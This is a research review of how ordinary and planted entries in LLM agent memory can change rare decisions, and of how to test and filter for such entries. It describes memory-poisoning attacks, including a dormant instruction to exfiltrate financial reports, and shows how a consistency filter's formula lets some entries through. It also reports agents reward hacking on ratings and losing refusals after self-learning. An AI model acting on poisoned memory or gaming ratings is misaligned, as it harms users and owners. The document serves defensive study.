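Some memory systems give less weight to old entries or delete entries that the agent seldom retrieves. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens planted records, but say that MINJA's attacker can plant them immediately before the victim's query. This does not help an attacker who wants an entry to stay dormant for months.

A rule that deletes unused entries would remove dormant ones first, planted or not. It would also delete a correct note about the year-end accounts by the following autumn. Lin and colleagues warn that rules based on recency or frequency of access can also make the opposite error, keeping a planted entry while discarding legitimate ones. Such a rule would favor *MemoryDojo*'s payloads because retrieval returns them so often.

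## Would testing the agent or reading its memory reveal a dormant entry?

An agent's owner can look for a dormant entry by running the agent on many tasks and watching for bad decisions, or by reading the memory store and working out how each entry would affect the agent if retrieved.

### What a clean test excludes

Suppose that an agent completes n independent test tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

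upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 270 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

The first three sizes come from MINJA's clean-query tests, which used 10 or 30 queries for one pair of terms and 270 for all nine pairs together. AgentPoison's largest clean test had 250 cases.

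In the earlier refund example, the agent acts on the entry in 0.36% of all tasks. The chance that a test of 200 ordinary tasks includes no such case is

(1 − 0.0036)^200 = 0.49

so about half of these tests would find nothing. A tester would need 831 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the entry take effect once. If the tester knew to ask about large refunds, where the agent acts on the entry 72% of the time, three tasks would give a 98% chance.

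This calculation assumes that the tester recognises the effect and that the agent makes no other mistakes. If the agent gets 5% of tasks wrong for unrelated reasons, the entry raises the error rate from 5% to at most 5.36%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a standard comparison would need about 60,000 tasks with the entry and as many without it.

### Rare topics in ordinary traffic

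Testers often draw their tasks from past traffic, which makes the results representative but leaves out most of the rare topics. A topic that accounts for one task in 1,000 is missing from 82% of random samples of 200 tasks. If the agent's work includes a hundred such topics, a 200-task sample covers about 18 of them on average.

The upper bound also applies only to queries like the ones in the test. Ten thousand faultless tasks from the spring rule out a failure rate above 0.03% for spring traffic, but they may include nothing about the year-end accounts. Testing each topic separately avoids this problem but requires many tests. Thirty queries on each of 1,000 topics make 30,000 tests, and even if the agent passed them all, its failure rate on any one topic could still be as high as 9.5%.

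Testing retrieval alone takes much less compute, because embedding retrieval doesn't require running the language model. A tester could put 100,000 logged queries through the retriever and count how often each entry surfaces. An entry that never surfaces has a retrieval rate below about 0.003% for that traffic. The tester would then have a list of entries that ordinary tests are unlikely to retrieve, but wouldn't know from the counts whether any of them are harmful.

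### Forecasts of rare behaviour

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a test. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model produces the harmful output, called the elicitation probability, rather than only recording whether it did. A query that seems safe may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. They use the highest probabilities in a sample to estimate how the risk grows with the number of queries.

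The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Write s(n) for the score that only one query in n exceeds. Among the riskiest queries, the relation is roughly a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × s(n) + b

Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. They tested 2024 versions of Claude without a memory store.

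These forecasts work when risk rises smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones. With a dormant entry, the risk is likely to jump, because the entry has no influence on the answer until it ranks high enough to be retrieved. The ten riskiest queries in a test could therefore contain no information about the entry. Jones and colleagues caution that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they forecast across at most three orders of magnitude.

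Later methods estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample answers from an unsafe model and reweight them to match the model under test. With 500 samples they can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would show no failure 95% of the time. But the tester has to supply the query, and finding the right one is the hard part in the refund example, since the agent usually acts on the entry once a large refund comes up.

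A search over queries is closer to what a tester needs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, generates variants of them and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach behaviour that one starting prompt in 1,000 would produce. The paper estimated the chance of extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 runs per estimate. That search can use answer length to measure its progress, but an entry that retrieval hasn't selected gives a tester no such signal.

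Eshra and colleagues build their prompts by converting random vectors into strings of tokens, and warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. They also point out that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which does use realistic conversations, loses resolution when an event is rare enough. Judging the estimates is also difficult. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9, and proposes a scoring rule that remains finite when an estimate is exactly zero, which a tester who has observed no failures might be tempted to report.

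Finding a query that retrieves the entry is much easier if the tester can read the entry. The tester can measure how similar each query is to the entry, even when the query doesn't retrieve it, and revise the query to raise that similarity. A language model could also read the entry and write queries to which the entry would apply.

### Reading the store

The owner of a text store can list, date, read and delete its entries, which nobody can do with a backdoor in a model's weights. An auditor can also inspect a text summary alongside its sources, as Lin and colleagues point out. With write logs and snapshots, the owner can see which session produced an entry and compare the store before and after that session.

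An agent sometimes uses more than the visible text. Some systems save the model's internal computations to avoid processing the same text again. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which reusing this saved state sometimes led to different decisions than recomputing it, even though the visible text was identical.

A reader must also recognise how an entry would affect the agent in a situation that hasn't arisen. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, give the example "always prioritize urgent-looking emails", which seems reasonable until a phishing email arrives. They cite a benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned entries. Entries that no attacker planted could be even harder to judge, because many are accurate records of work that went well. In some cases the problem isn't in any single entry. Lin and colleagues report experiments from *MemForm*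 (2026) in which an agent's behaviour changed with which experiences it kept or the order in which it consolidated them, even though each experience was valid.

### Replaying a decision with and without an entry

A replay test runs the same query with and without an entry and compares the two decisions. A tester can delete an entry and repeat logged queries to find out whether it influenced past work. Forcing an entry into the prompt for queries that would not have retrieved it tests what the entry could do. Pulipaka and colleagues used the second method when they kept planted entries in the prompt to measure usage.

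The *MemPoison* benchmark (not the attack of the same name) quantifies this comparison with a match score from 0 to 1, which measures how closely an answer fits the one the attacker intended.

influence = match score with the entry − match score without it

activation shift = influence in the trigger context − influence in a normal context

The researchers applied these measures to planted entries that the memory system had stored and retrieved. For dormant entries, influence averaged 0.414 in the trigger context, and the activation shift averaged 0.242. If both averages cover the same cases, influence in normal contexts was about 0.17, so the entries had some effect even without the trigger, at least once they were in the prompt. Some of that 0.17 may reflect changes in wording that don't matter, because the match score relies on overlapping words.

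Removing the planted text from the prompt was very effective. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the one the attacker intended. In "split" cases, the attacker spreads the harmful content over several entries. The last column shows a further test, in which the researchers deleted the planted text from the store and ran retrieval again, so other entries could take its place.

| Planted content | In the prompt | Removed from the prompt | Poisoned answers corrected by deletion from the store |
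|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 37.4 | 1.1 | 96.4 |
| Split | 86.2 | 1.8 | 90.5 |
| Dormant | 53.9 | 3.0 | 93.1 |

The researchers knew which text to remove and which query to use, but an owner would have to try every entry. With 1,000 entries and five queries written for each, running every query with and without its entry takes 10,000 runs. That is feasible, but the store also contains 499,500 pairs of entries, and testing them all would take millions of runs. Testing only pairs that are retrieved together would take fewer.

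Testing entries one at a time can also give the wrong answer. *MemPoison* measures how two entries interact:

interaction = influence of A + influence of B − influence of A and B together

If a harmful answer requires both entries A and B, and the full effect is 1, removing either entry prevents the harm, so the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If A and B are instead copies of the same harmful statement, removing only one changes nothing, and the interaction is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A tester who deleted the copies one at a time would conclude that both were harmless. This could realistically happen because memory systems often copy planted content into later entries. For the split attacks in *MemPoison*, the average interaction was 0.176, which is consistent with harm that depends on having the entries together.

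Related methods vary what else is in the prompt. *ReplayLens* (2026) describes one that tests an entry by itself and then among the rest of the memory bank. Other methods replace a step in the agent's past work or delete entries before the agent answers again.

A tester must also avoid repeating real actions. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against malicious text in tool results, reruns an agent's step without side effects, using both the original text and a cleaned version. It runs each version more than once because the same prompt can lead to different actions. This approach would let a tester replay a refund decision without paying anyone.

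Replay works equally well for entries that no attacker planted, because testers only check whether the decision changes. Someone still has to judge which decision was better. In the refund example, an entry that requires a manager's approval and one that waives it could produce equally large changes. Testers can also edit an entry instead of deleting it. In the experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, agents' notes sometimes overstated a user's claim, and editing those notes reduced the agents' later reliance on the claim.

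Test results apply only to the store as it was at the time, because every new entry can change what retrieval returns. When *MemPoison* increased the history from 50 to 500 records in two existing memory systems, the share of corrupted answers fell by 11 to 25 percentage points. Deleting old records could have the opposite effect and bring a dormant entry back into the prompt.

### Filters that act before storage

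A write-time filter accepts or rejects an entry before anyone has sent the query that would trigger it. *MemPoison* tests such filters on 1,227 human-reviewed cases. In 353 direct cases, a single entry is openly harmful, such as a false claim that a company's software has moved to the attacker's address. In 253 split cases, several harmless-looking entries become harmful together. In 621 dormant cases, the entry matters only when a certain condition later arises naturally. One example is an instruction to send a hidden copy of the end-of-month financial report to an outside address.

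The researchers ran each case with three memory formats. Without a defence, the attack corrupted 67.9% of answers when the store kept text as intact chunks, 56.6% when it held separate facts, and 63.1% when it combined raw records with notes and summaries. The agent retrieved three entries for each query. The table shows the percentage of answers corrupted at each level, averaged over the formats and ten models.

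| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Consistency check against stored memories | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Filter for unusual content | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 |
| Language model as judge | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Lower rank for less trusted sources | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Consistency check, unusual-content filter and source ranking | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

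*MemPoison* concludes that write-time filters have a structural blind spot for split and dormant attacks. Its results for the consistency check support this, since the check removed 89% of the corruption from direct attacks but only 56% from split attacks and 64% from dormant ones. The language-model judge, however, removed similar shares of the corruption from direct attacks (73%) and dormant attacks (75%), so dormant attacks left more corruption mainly because they succeeded more often to begin with.

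A judge can stop a dormant attack without knowing the trigger if the text looks suspicious. For example, an outside address in an instruction about financial reports is a good reason to block the entry. A mistaken lesson from ordinary work usually contains no such warning sign.

The formula behind the consistency check shows how much it depends on such signs. The check compares each new entry with trusted memories already in the store and calculates

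risk = 0.45 × word overlap + 0.35 × conflicting address + 0.20 × update language

The check rejects the entry if the highest risk exceeds 0.58. "Conflicting address" covers mismatched web domains, email addresses and similar items, and "update language" covers words such as "replace" or "switch". Each term is at most 1. An entry on a subject that no trusted memory mentions has no word overlap, so its risk cannot exceed 0.55 and the check always accepts it. If an entry has neither a conflicting address nor update language, its risk cannot exceed 0.45. The check would therefore accept the lesson "large refunds do not need a manager's approval" even if the store contained the opposite rule.

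The clean-accuracy results reveal little about how many harmless entries these filters reject. Accuracy was 93.7% with the consistency check and 94.4% without a defence, but the clean tests wrote only background records to memory, which the consistency check and the unusual-content filter admit automatically. The researchers aimed for thresholds that would keep 85% of clean memories in a separate calibration set. That implies rejecting 15% of harmless entries, though the actual rate could differ.

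To show the harm of rejecting too much, the researchers tested a control that refused every update. It was only 2.2% accurate on tasks that required legitimate new information. A filter that rejects mostly unusual notes would reduce average accuracy less, but it could remove the information an agent needs for a rare task.

### Comparing retrieved entries with each other

The defence by Wei and colleagues examines entries after retrieval, when the query is available. For each retrieved entry, the agent's model writes out the reasoning that connects the entry to the query. The system reduces this to a sequence of entities and relations, and calculates how far each sequence diverges from the others. It removes an entry if

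divergence from the other reasoning paths > threshold

and saves the rejected reasoning as a lesson. Before the agent acts, the system compares its plan with these lessons and asks it to revise a plan that resembles one of them.

A dormant entry that escapes a write-time filter could fail this test, because the trigger is now part of the input. If four past cases lead the agent to ignore a suspicious email and one entry leads it to comply, that entry stands out. In their abstract, Wei and colleagues report that the defence reduced attack success by more than 95% overall. They report a reduction of over 97% on the health-record agent EHRAgent, but of more than 60% for indirect attacks that build on their own errors.

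They describe the effect on benign tasks as minimal, because the defence had the highest accuracy on those tasks of any they compared. But accuracy doesn't show how often the defence removes a harmless entry (its false-positive rate), since an agent can lose a useful entry and still answer correctly. Deshmukh and Das write in *MemShield* that no existing defence provides a finite-sample bound on false positives that still holds when the language model changes. Without such a bound, an owner has to repeat the measurement for each new model. Even if a test on 270 harmless entries produced no false alarms, a false-positive rate of 1.1% would still be possible by the earlier formula.

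Comparison is weakest on rare topics, where the store may contain only one relevant entry. An adapted version of the defence in *MemForm* skips validation when there is a single record, since there is nothing to compare it with. Retrieving more entries may not help, because similarity search can return mostly irrelevant ones, as Yuan and colleagues found. If only one of five entries is useful, it could differ from the other four, and the system might then reject the only correct note about a rare exception.

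The majority can also be wrong. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that this defence fails when an attacker floods the store with consistent forged entries. An agent could produce a similar majority without an attacker if it repeats a mistake and saves each case. The comparison would catch an unplanted error that conflicts with several correct entries, but not one that most of the entries share.

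### Checks that look for mistakes

Some defences depend on evidence that only an attacker would leave. *MemShield* uses metadata about each entry's origin and handling to look for coordinated attacks, but an agent's isolated mistake involves no coordination.

Other systems check memory quality whether or not there is an attacker. *Truth-Maintained Memory Agent* verifies information before storing it and keeps disputed content separate and flagged. *MemGuard* (2026) labels each memory with a verifier's judgement, a confidence value, usage statistics and links to conflicting entries, then uses these to give risky experiences less weight and to retire stale or conflicting ones.

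*MemGuard* outperformed ReasoningBank, an earlier memory system, in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on one set of web tasks and 2.4 to 3.5 points on terminal and software tasks. These gains are in average success rates, which could improve even if the system kept a bad entry about a rare task or retired a good one. The verifier also rates the work that produced the memory. If an agent correctly approved a refund without a manager because the customer had a special contract, the verifier should rate that work as a success. A lesson drawn from it that omits the contract could receive the same good rating and mislead the agent on the next large refund.

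## Does ordinary, unplanted memory change rare decisions?

The refund lesson that leaves out the customer's contract is an invented example. To show that something like it happens in a real agent, a researcher would have to find an entry that meets four conditions:

- Origin: the entry arose from ordinary use, and nobody wrote it to produce the effect.
- Idleness: retrieval passed over the entry for a long run of queries.
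- Rare query: an uncommon kind of query then retrieved it.
- Removal: the agent decides differently on that query once the entry and any copies of it are gone.

If a study's memory entry didn't come from ordinary use, the researchers may have built the effect in. The entry doesn't have to be harmful, but it does have to have been idle. Otherwise its effect is part of the agent's everyday behaviour, which ordinary tests can catch. Idleness is better counted in queries than in days, since an agent that nobody uses for a year retrieves nothing. The study also has to test the decision with the entry removed, because the model might have made the same decision without it.

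### How much of a store is seldom retrieved

How far individual entries fall below the average retrieval rate, k divided by the size of the store, depends partly on hubness, a property of high-dimensional data that Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, analysed. They count how often each point appears among the nearest neighbours of the others:

O_k(x) = number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours

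Every point has k nearest neighbours, so O_k averages exactly k in any number of dimensions. The spread around the average is what changes. As the number of dimensions rises, a few points come to appear in a great many neighbour lists, while many points appear in hardly any. Researchers call the popular points hubs. The documentation paper for a software package, *scikit-hubness* (2019), defines antihubs as points that never turn up as neighbours at all. *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, gives a formula for their share:

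antihub share = number of points with O_k = 0 / number of all points

For standard Gaussian data (random points from a bell-shaped distribution), this share grows with the number of dimensions.

Hubs arise because some points lie nearer the centre of the data than others, a bias that *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) calls spatial centrality. Suppose that the queries are random points in d dimensions, with independent coordinates of mean zero and variance one. Then, for a given entry x,

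average squared distance from the queries to x = d + |x|²

An entry near the centre has a small |x|, so it is closer to the queries on average, whatever they are about. In two or three dimensions this advantage hardly matters, because a large store has some entry very close to almost any query, and that entry ranks first. In hundreds of dimensions no entry is very close and all the distances are similar, so a small advantage can decide the ranking. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, but it has an equivalent bias. An entry's average similarity to the queries is the dot product of its unit vector with the mean of the queries' unit vectors, so it is higher for entries that point in the direction the queries share. In an agent's memory, a bland note about its usual work would probably be a hub, and a note on an odd subject would probably be an antihub.

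It is hard to say how strong the effect is in a real memory store. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) reports that Radovanović and colleagues attribute hubness to intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. An embedding of 1,536 numbers may have far fewer such directions. The standard measure of hubness also treats the stored points as the queries, whereas an agent's queries come from its users. A query that repeats an entry's text has a similarity of 1 with it, so almost any entry can be retrieved by some query, and an antihub can therefore be dormant rather than lost. The same paper notes that hubness appears in lists of the k nearest neighbours but not among all points within a fixed distance. A memory system that returns every entry above a similarity threshold might therefore have fewer entries that are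 rarely retrieved.

Direct counts from agents are scarce. The closest are in *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026), which reports that a small set of states receives a large share of memory accesses, while the agent seldom retrieves many others and makes more prediction errors on them. This concentration was stronger when a language model chose the agent's moves than when the agent moved at random. However, the paper's statistical analysis counts how often the agent visited each state of its environment, not how often an assistant retrieves a note about a customer. The agent may also make more errors on seldom-visited states simply because it has fewer records of them.

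A deletion experiment gives a rough idea of how many stored records an agent can lose with little effect on accuracy. Xiong, Lin and colleagues, who named experience-following in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, ran the health-record agent EHRAgent on 2,392 tasks and had it retrieve four past records for each. When the agent saved only work that matched the known answer, its store grew to 1,012 records. The researchers then added a rule that deleted any record not retrieved in a 200-task period. With that rule, the store ended at 302 records, and accuracy went from 38.9% to 39.0%.

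About 700 records, or 70% of the store, had therefore gone at least one period without a retrieval. Some may simply have been new, because the rule as written makes no exception for a record added just before the check. Idle records are also to be expected from arithmetic alone. If an agent picked four records at random from 1,000 for each task, the share it never picked in 200 tasks would be

(1 − 4/1000)^200 = 0.45

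The steady accuracy suggests that the deleted records rarely mattered for common tasks, but it provides little evidence about rare ones. The standard error at this accuracy is about one percentage point, or 24 tasks, so the deletions could have changed a few unusual decisions without visibly changing the average.

*AgentIR* (2026) reports the age of the sessions needed to answer questions in LongMemEval, a benchmark for long-term conversational memory. For several types of question, half of those sessions were in the most recent 20% to 27% of the history. Old entries were needed less often than new ones, but the benchmark's designers chose the questions, so ordinary use may differ. Nobody appears to have published how often a working assistant retrieves each entry in its memory.

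### Mistakes that spread through use

So large stores almost certainly contain idle entries. There is also good evidence that unplanted entries can change decisions. Xiong and colleagues compared an agent that saved every result with one that kept only its original records and one that saved only correct results. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

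| Agent | Original records only | Saves everything | Saves only correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 16.9 | 13.0 | 38.9 |
| Driving | 40.5 | 32.5 | 50.9 |
| Detecting network attacks | 60.3 | 60.0 | 63.3 |

The first two agents performed worse when they saved everything than when they learned nothing. To find out why, the researchers reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's own past driving in them with the correct path. Performance improved immediately, and the gap between the original run and the rerun widened over time in the versions that saved everything or used a language model to choose what to save. Only the content of the retrieved records differed, so the comparison is close to a removal test, though it tests the records together rather than one at a time.

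These mistakes spread because the agent retrieves an old record, copies its error, and saves the result, which it later copies in turn. An entry the agent never retrieves cannot spread errors this way. The study therefore shows that an agent's ordinary mistakes can shape its later decisions through records it uses often.

Xiong and colleagues also found records that made poor examples even though their queries resembled the new task, a problem they call misaligned experience replay. One of their deletion rules removes such records by tracking how well the agent does each time it uses them, and it raised the health-record agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%. But the rule applies only to records that have been retrieved at least five times, so a bad record retrieved once a year would stay in memory for years.

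*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a related cycle, called error reproduction, in agents that save rules, summaries and skills drawn from their work. The agent acts on a faulty rule, then derives the same fault again from the record of what it did. As with copies of a planted entry, deleting the original rule may not be enough to remove the fault. The paper's alternative design saves only what happened and how it turned out, and the agent works out new guidance for each task. This design had the highest overall success on held-out tasks among the memory designs compared.

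### Misevolution in agents that learn from their own work

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term misevolution for cases where an agent's own learning leads it to undesirable or harmful behaviour. The paper covers changes to models, tools and workflows as well as memory. In the memory experiments, agents deteriorated in two ways.

The first was a drop in refusals of harmful requests. SE-Agent, a coding agent running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on software-repair tasks and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then placed those strategies in its prompt and asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before the learning to 54.4% afterwards, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases after the learning, the agent neither refused nor produced code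 that counted as a successful attack.

This result fits part of the pattern. Nobody planted the strategies, and they affected a kind of request that never came up in the work that produced them. An owner who tested the agent only on software repair would have missed the change. But the strategies had just been learned and were in the prompt for every request, so none had been idle. The comparison with the memory-free agent also doesn't show which strategy mattered, or whether any long passage of coding advice would have weakened the refusals.

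The second kind of deterioration was what Shao and colleagues call deployment-time reward hacking, in which an agent repeats whatever earned good ratings even when it no longer serves the user. They wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings followed by a new query. In one, a medical agent's past successes lead it to offer reassurance and suggest deep breathing to a user who has been shot. Top models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without memory, every model was safe in every case.

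The gunshot case shows that a lesson that is sound for ordinary queries can fail on a rare one. However, the researchers wrote both the history and the query, so these cases show that a model can misapply such an experience, but not how often real work would bring such a history and query together.

A prompt that told the agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves reduced both problems. The average rate of unsafe actions in the reward-hacking cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. SE-Agent's refusal rate rose to 66.9%, still well below where it had started. How often agents use an entry evidently depends on how the system presents it as well as on what it contains.

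### A new entry or an old one

In a third experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B, and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. The agent's safety held steady until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

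The change was abrupt, as it would be if a dormant entry had become active, but the refund record was at most ten rounds old. Two different events can produce the same sudden jump. Let M be the memory store, e an entry in it, q a familiar query and q′ a rare one.

new entry: decision(q, M + e) ≠ decision(q, M), where the agent has just written e

dormant entry: decision(q′, M) ≠ decision(q′, M − e), where e has long been idle

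When a new entry is added to the store, the agent handles familiar queries differently from then on, so regular testing will find the change, as it did here. A dormant entry is already in the store and changes the agent's behavior only when an unfamiliar query retrieves it. Tests on familiar queries would therefore look normal both before and after that query.

The service experiment shows the first event, but only the second is dormancy. Evidence for the first is also limited, because there were only ten test queries and each one moves the unsafe rate by ten percentage points. The explanation is based on reading the logs and wasn't tested by deleting the refund record and running the queries again. The record might also have later affected a rarer kind of request, but the experiment didn't look for that.

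The possibility is well known in theory. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) survey 683 papers and describe stored items that have no influence until the agent retrieves them. They argue that harmless information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it outside the conditions in which it was valid. They find few studies that retest agents after learning resumes, the kind of study most likely to catch an old entry taking effect.

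### Misleading memories written for a test

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for memory misevolution. It has 108 question-answering cases in areas such as health, finance and food safety, and 83 in which an agent uses tools. A language model wrote a pool of correct and misleading memories for each case, and people reviewed them. The misleading memories are mostly accurate but omit a caveat or stretch a conclusion. For example, a memory might record that a medicine relieves headaches but leave out who should not take it.

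Each case has three rounds of related queries, and the agent's answer from one round joins the memory pool for the next. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about safe but inconvenient answers. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe responses for five open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B.

| Cases | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
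| Questions, no feedback | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| Questions, biased feedback | 83.0 | 88.2 |
| Tool use, no feedback | 78.8 | 86.2 |
| Tool use, biased feedback | 78.1 | 91.8 |

Most of the unsafe behaviour was present in the first round, before the agent had added anything of its own, and came from misleading memories that the researchers had commissioned. On questions without feedback, the agent's accumulated answers made no difference on average. Unsafe behaviour grew on tool-use cases, which is better evidence of misevolution, and biased feedback roughly doubled that growth.

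A control group without memory was significantly safer, so the pools did change the responses. But Xie and colleagues built each pool around its query, and the harmful content was relevant from the start. They also rewrote the queries using persuasion techniques such as time pressure. The benchmark measures how well a model resists bad memories it has already been given, which helps estimate a usage rate but does not measure idleness.

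The misleading entries all lack a caveat, which does no harm until someone it applies to asks the question. If one user in a thousand should avoid the medicine, the entry leads to good advice for all but that one. Such an entry can be retrieved often and still change only rare decisions for the worse. It isn't dormant by the definition used here, because the agent acts on it constantly, but it would be just as likely as a dormant entry to pass a test of ordinary queries.

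### True memories used in the wrong place

Even a true and complete entry can do harm in a conversation where it doesn't belong. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this. (It has the same first author as *Hidden in Memory*, the study of planted preferences.) In 200 of its cases, the query concerns one part of life, such as health, and the memory also contains facts from another, such as education. The model fails if the unrelated facts clearly distort its answer. Another 200 cases test whether stored beliefs about the user make the model agree with the user when it should be objective.

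The median failure rate was 53% for unrelated facts and 97.8% for stored beliefs. On unrelated facts, the models' failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3-235B. These figures seem to contradict *Hidden in Memory*, where assistants used a planted preference in at most 6% of unrelated conversations.

Most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the cases. *Hidden in Memory* paired its entries with unrelated conversations without selecting for failures. *PersistBench* searched over pairs of memories and queries, kept those that made models fail, and confirmed them on other models. It describes its cases on unrelated facts as realistic but curated to be challenging. When the researchers randomly shuffled the memories among the cases, failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their original levels. A model that had failed half the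 time would then fail between 4% and 25% of the time.

The scoring also raises the numbers. Each model answered three times, and one bad answer counted as a failure. If p is the chance of a bad answer on a given case, then

chance of failing the case = 1 − (1 − p)³

The median model's failure rate of 53% means that the share of its answers that are bad (p) is 22% if all the cases are equally risky, or 53% if the model always fails on some cases and never on the rest. The true share is between those values.

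The shuffled control is a useful removal test because it shows that the particular memories caused the failures, and that the models weren't simply answering those queries poorly. The memories are ordinary facts that an assistant would save. But the researchers generated them and put all of them in every prompt, so the benchmark has no retrieval step that could leave an entry idle. Its search is still relevant to dormancy because it shows that some pairings of harmless facts and harmless queries reliably go wrong, and that a random sample contains far fewer of them.

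Retrieval could also cause mistakes by separating an entry from others that explain it. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) gives an example from CIMemories, a benchmark that tests whether memories leak from one part of life into another. One memory records that "she" began weekly therapy sessions, and only earlier memories show that she is the girlfriend of a man called Troy. The study did not use CIMemories because splitting up its memories could change their meaning. A memory system that returns only the five best matches splits up memories on every query. A rare question about therapy might retrieve the entry about the sessions without the ones that identify her, and the assistant might then attribute the sessions to the wrong person. A true entry could plausibly cause a mistake this way after a long idle period, though nobody has shown it happening.

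### Entries from another user

In a shared store, a correct entry can also be retrieved for another user's query, where it doesn't apply. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study this kind of unintentional contamination between users of agents that share state in *No Attacker Needed*. Suppose an analyst tells a company's shared agent that "revenue" means revenue after refunds, and the agent saves this. The definition is right for her department. Eight months later, someone preparing a tax return asks the agent for revenue. The agent retrieves her definition, and the person reports the wrong figure. MINJA deliberately exploited this sharing of entries between users.

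Lin and colleagues describe a related study, MemLeak, which traced leaks of private information to a shared memory store that returned other users' entries. In tests with synthetic users, separating the stores or checking who owned each entry could block these leaks. Either measure would also stop the tax mistake, but the agent would lose the shared knowledge that makes it worth having. MemLeak does not measure whether another user's entry changes a decision.

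### How the studies measure up

The table applies the four conditions to the experiments that measured an effect on behaviour.

| Experiment | Origin | Idleness | Rare query | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, driving agent | Met | Not met | Not met | Corrected the retrieved records |
| Shao and colleagues, SE-Agent | Met | Not met | Met (harmful requests) | Compared with no memory |
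| Shao and colleagues, 40 cases | Written by researchers | Not met | Met in some cases | Compared with no memory |
| Shao and colleagues, customer service | Met, with simulated users | Not met | Not met | Not tested |
| Xie and colleagues | Written for the test | Not met | Not met | Compared with no memory |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Written for the test | Not met | Found by search | Shuffled the memories |

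None of these experiments meets the idleness condition. They either put every memory in the prompt or tested the agent soon after it had learned something, so no entry had time to go unread. SE-Agent comes closest to a clean demonstration, since its own lessons changed its response to requests it had not met while learning. Idle entries exist, and ordinary memories can change decisions, but no study has yet shown an ordinary memory sitting idle and then changing a decision.

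That gap exists partly because the effect is hard to test. A researcher has to run an agent long enough for an unplanted entry to become idle and for a matching query to then retrieve it, without knowing in advance which entry to watch. The lack of a demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the effect is rare.

### Protective entries that disappear

Ordinary memory can also change a rare decision by losing an entry that would have prevented a mistake. For example, a rule that deletes unused entries could easily remove a rarely used note to ask a manager before approving a large refund.

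The deletion rule that Xiong and colleagues tested on EHRAgent shows how quickly such a note could go. In the earlier example, the agent retrieves the entry in 90% of large-refund tasks, or 0.45% of all tasks. The chance that it goes unretrieved for 200 tasks is

(1 − 0.0045)^200 = 0.41

so the rule has a 41% chance of deleting the entry in each period. The chance that it survives twelve periods, about the length of the EHRAgent experiment, is

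(1 − 0.41)^12 = 0.002

or one in 500. Now suppose that retrieval also returns the entry on 2% of other tasks, where it is of no use. It then surfaces on 2.44% of all tasks, and its chance of surviving twelve periods rises to 92%. The rule protects entries that turn up where they aren't wanted and deletes those that appear only when needed.

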